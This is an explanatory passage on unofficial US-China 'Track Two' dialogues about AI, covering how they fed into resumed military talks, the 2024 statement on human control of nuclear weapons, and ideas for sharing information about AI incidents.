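Private meetings between experts and former officials, which diplomats call Track Two, provide some of the groundwork for official agreements. Think tanks and universities often organise them. Samm Sacks of the research group New America said in KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* that participants can speak more candidly than serving officials because they do not have to reach a public consensus. She had attended several such discussions on AI in Shanghai and Beijing that summer.

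Governments can use unofficial dialogues to try out ideas without committing themselves. After China suspended military talks with the United States in 2022, American officials used these dialogues to test proposals for how to restart the talks, at what level and on which subjects. Sarah Beran, then the top China official on the National Security Council, said they took the results back into formal negotiations. In November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to resume the military talks.

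Jack Shanahan, a retired American general, gives unofficial talks much of the credit for the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons, and told KPBS that years of quiet discussion had made it possible. He took part in the talks, so he knows what the experts discussed, but he also has a reason to think their work mattered. The statement was also fairly easy for both governments to accept because it did not require them to reveal anything about their nuclear forces or their AI.

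Experts could help develop an incident channel by comparing definitions and practising with imaginary cases. Chan proposed that the official talks begin in a similar way, with "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents, some of it already public. This would let the two sides practise before either revealed a secret. Testing methods may also be a suitable topic for unofficial meetings, since researchers already publish many of them.

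Unofficial talks are much less suited to discussing actual capabilities. Outside experts may not know what an unreleased model can do, and those who do may break the law or a contract by telling a foreign colleague. Participants also told KPBS that the Trump administration was less engaged with these talks than its predecessors, which makes their ideas less likely to reach the negotiators. Chan stressed that official talks matter especially on the Chinese side, where a signal from the top shows others that they may take part.
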